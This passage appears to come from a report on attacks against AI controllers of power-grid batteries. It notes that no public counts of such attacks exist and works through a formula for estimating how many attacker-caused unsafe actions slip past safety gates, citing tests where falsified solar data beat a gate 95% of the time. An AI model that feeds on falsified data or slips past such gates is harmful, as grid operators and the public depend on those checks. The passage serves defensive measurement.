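None of these estimates covers attacks that mislead an AI grid controller. GovAI, Frenos and AISI study attacks carried out with AI's help. Centrii studies attackers who take over the platforms that command batteries, an attack that would work whether or not a trained model normally decides when to charge them. Researchers would need counts of attempted attacks and of AI grid controllers in use to estimate how often attackers target these systems, and a count of successful attempts to estimate the success rate. No public source has any of these counts.

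Records from safety gates could supply some of the missing data. Suppose that in one year gates block B unsafe actions caused by attackers, and that gates miss a share m of such actions. The expected number that got through is then

B × m / (1 − m)

If gates blocked 40 such actions and missed 3%, about one got through. If they missed 20%, 10 got through. If they missed 95%, as the ordinary gate in Xia's tests did when attackers falsified the solar data, 760 got through. A short list of blocked attacks could therefore mean that attacks are rare or that the gates miss most of them, so utilities would also have to test their gates against realistic false data. They would also have to separate blocked attacks from the AI's ordinary mistakes.
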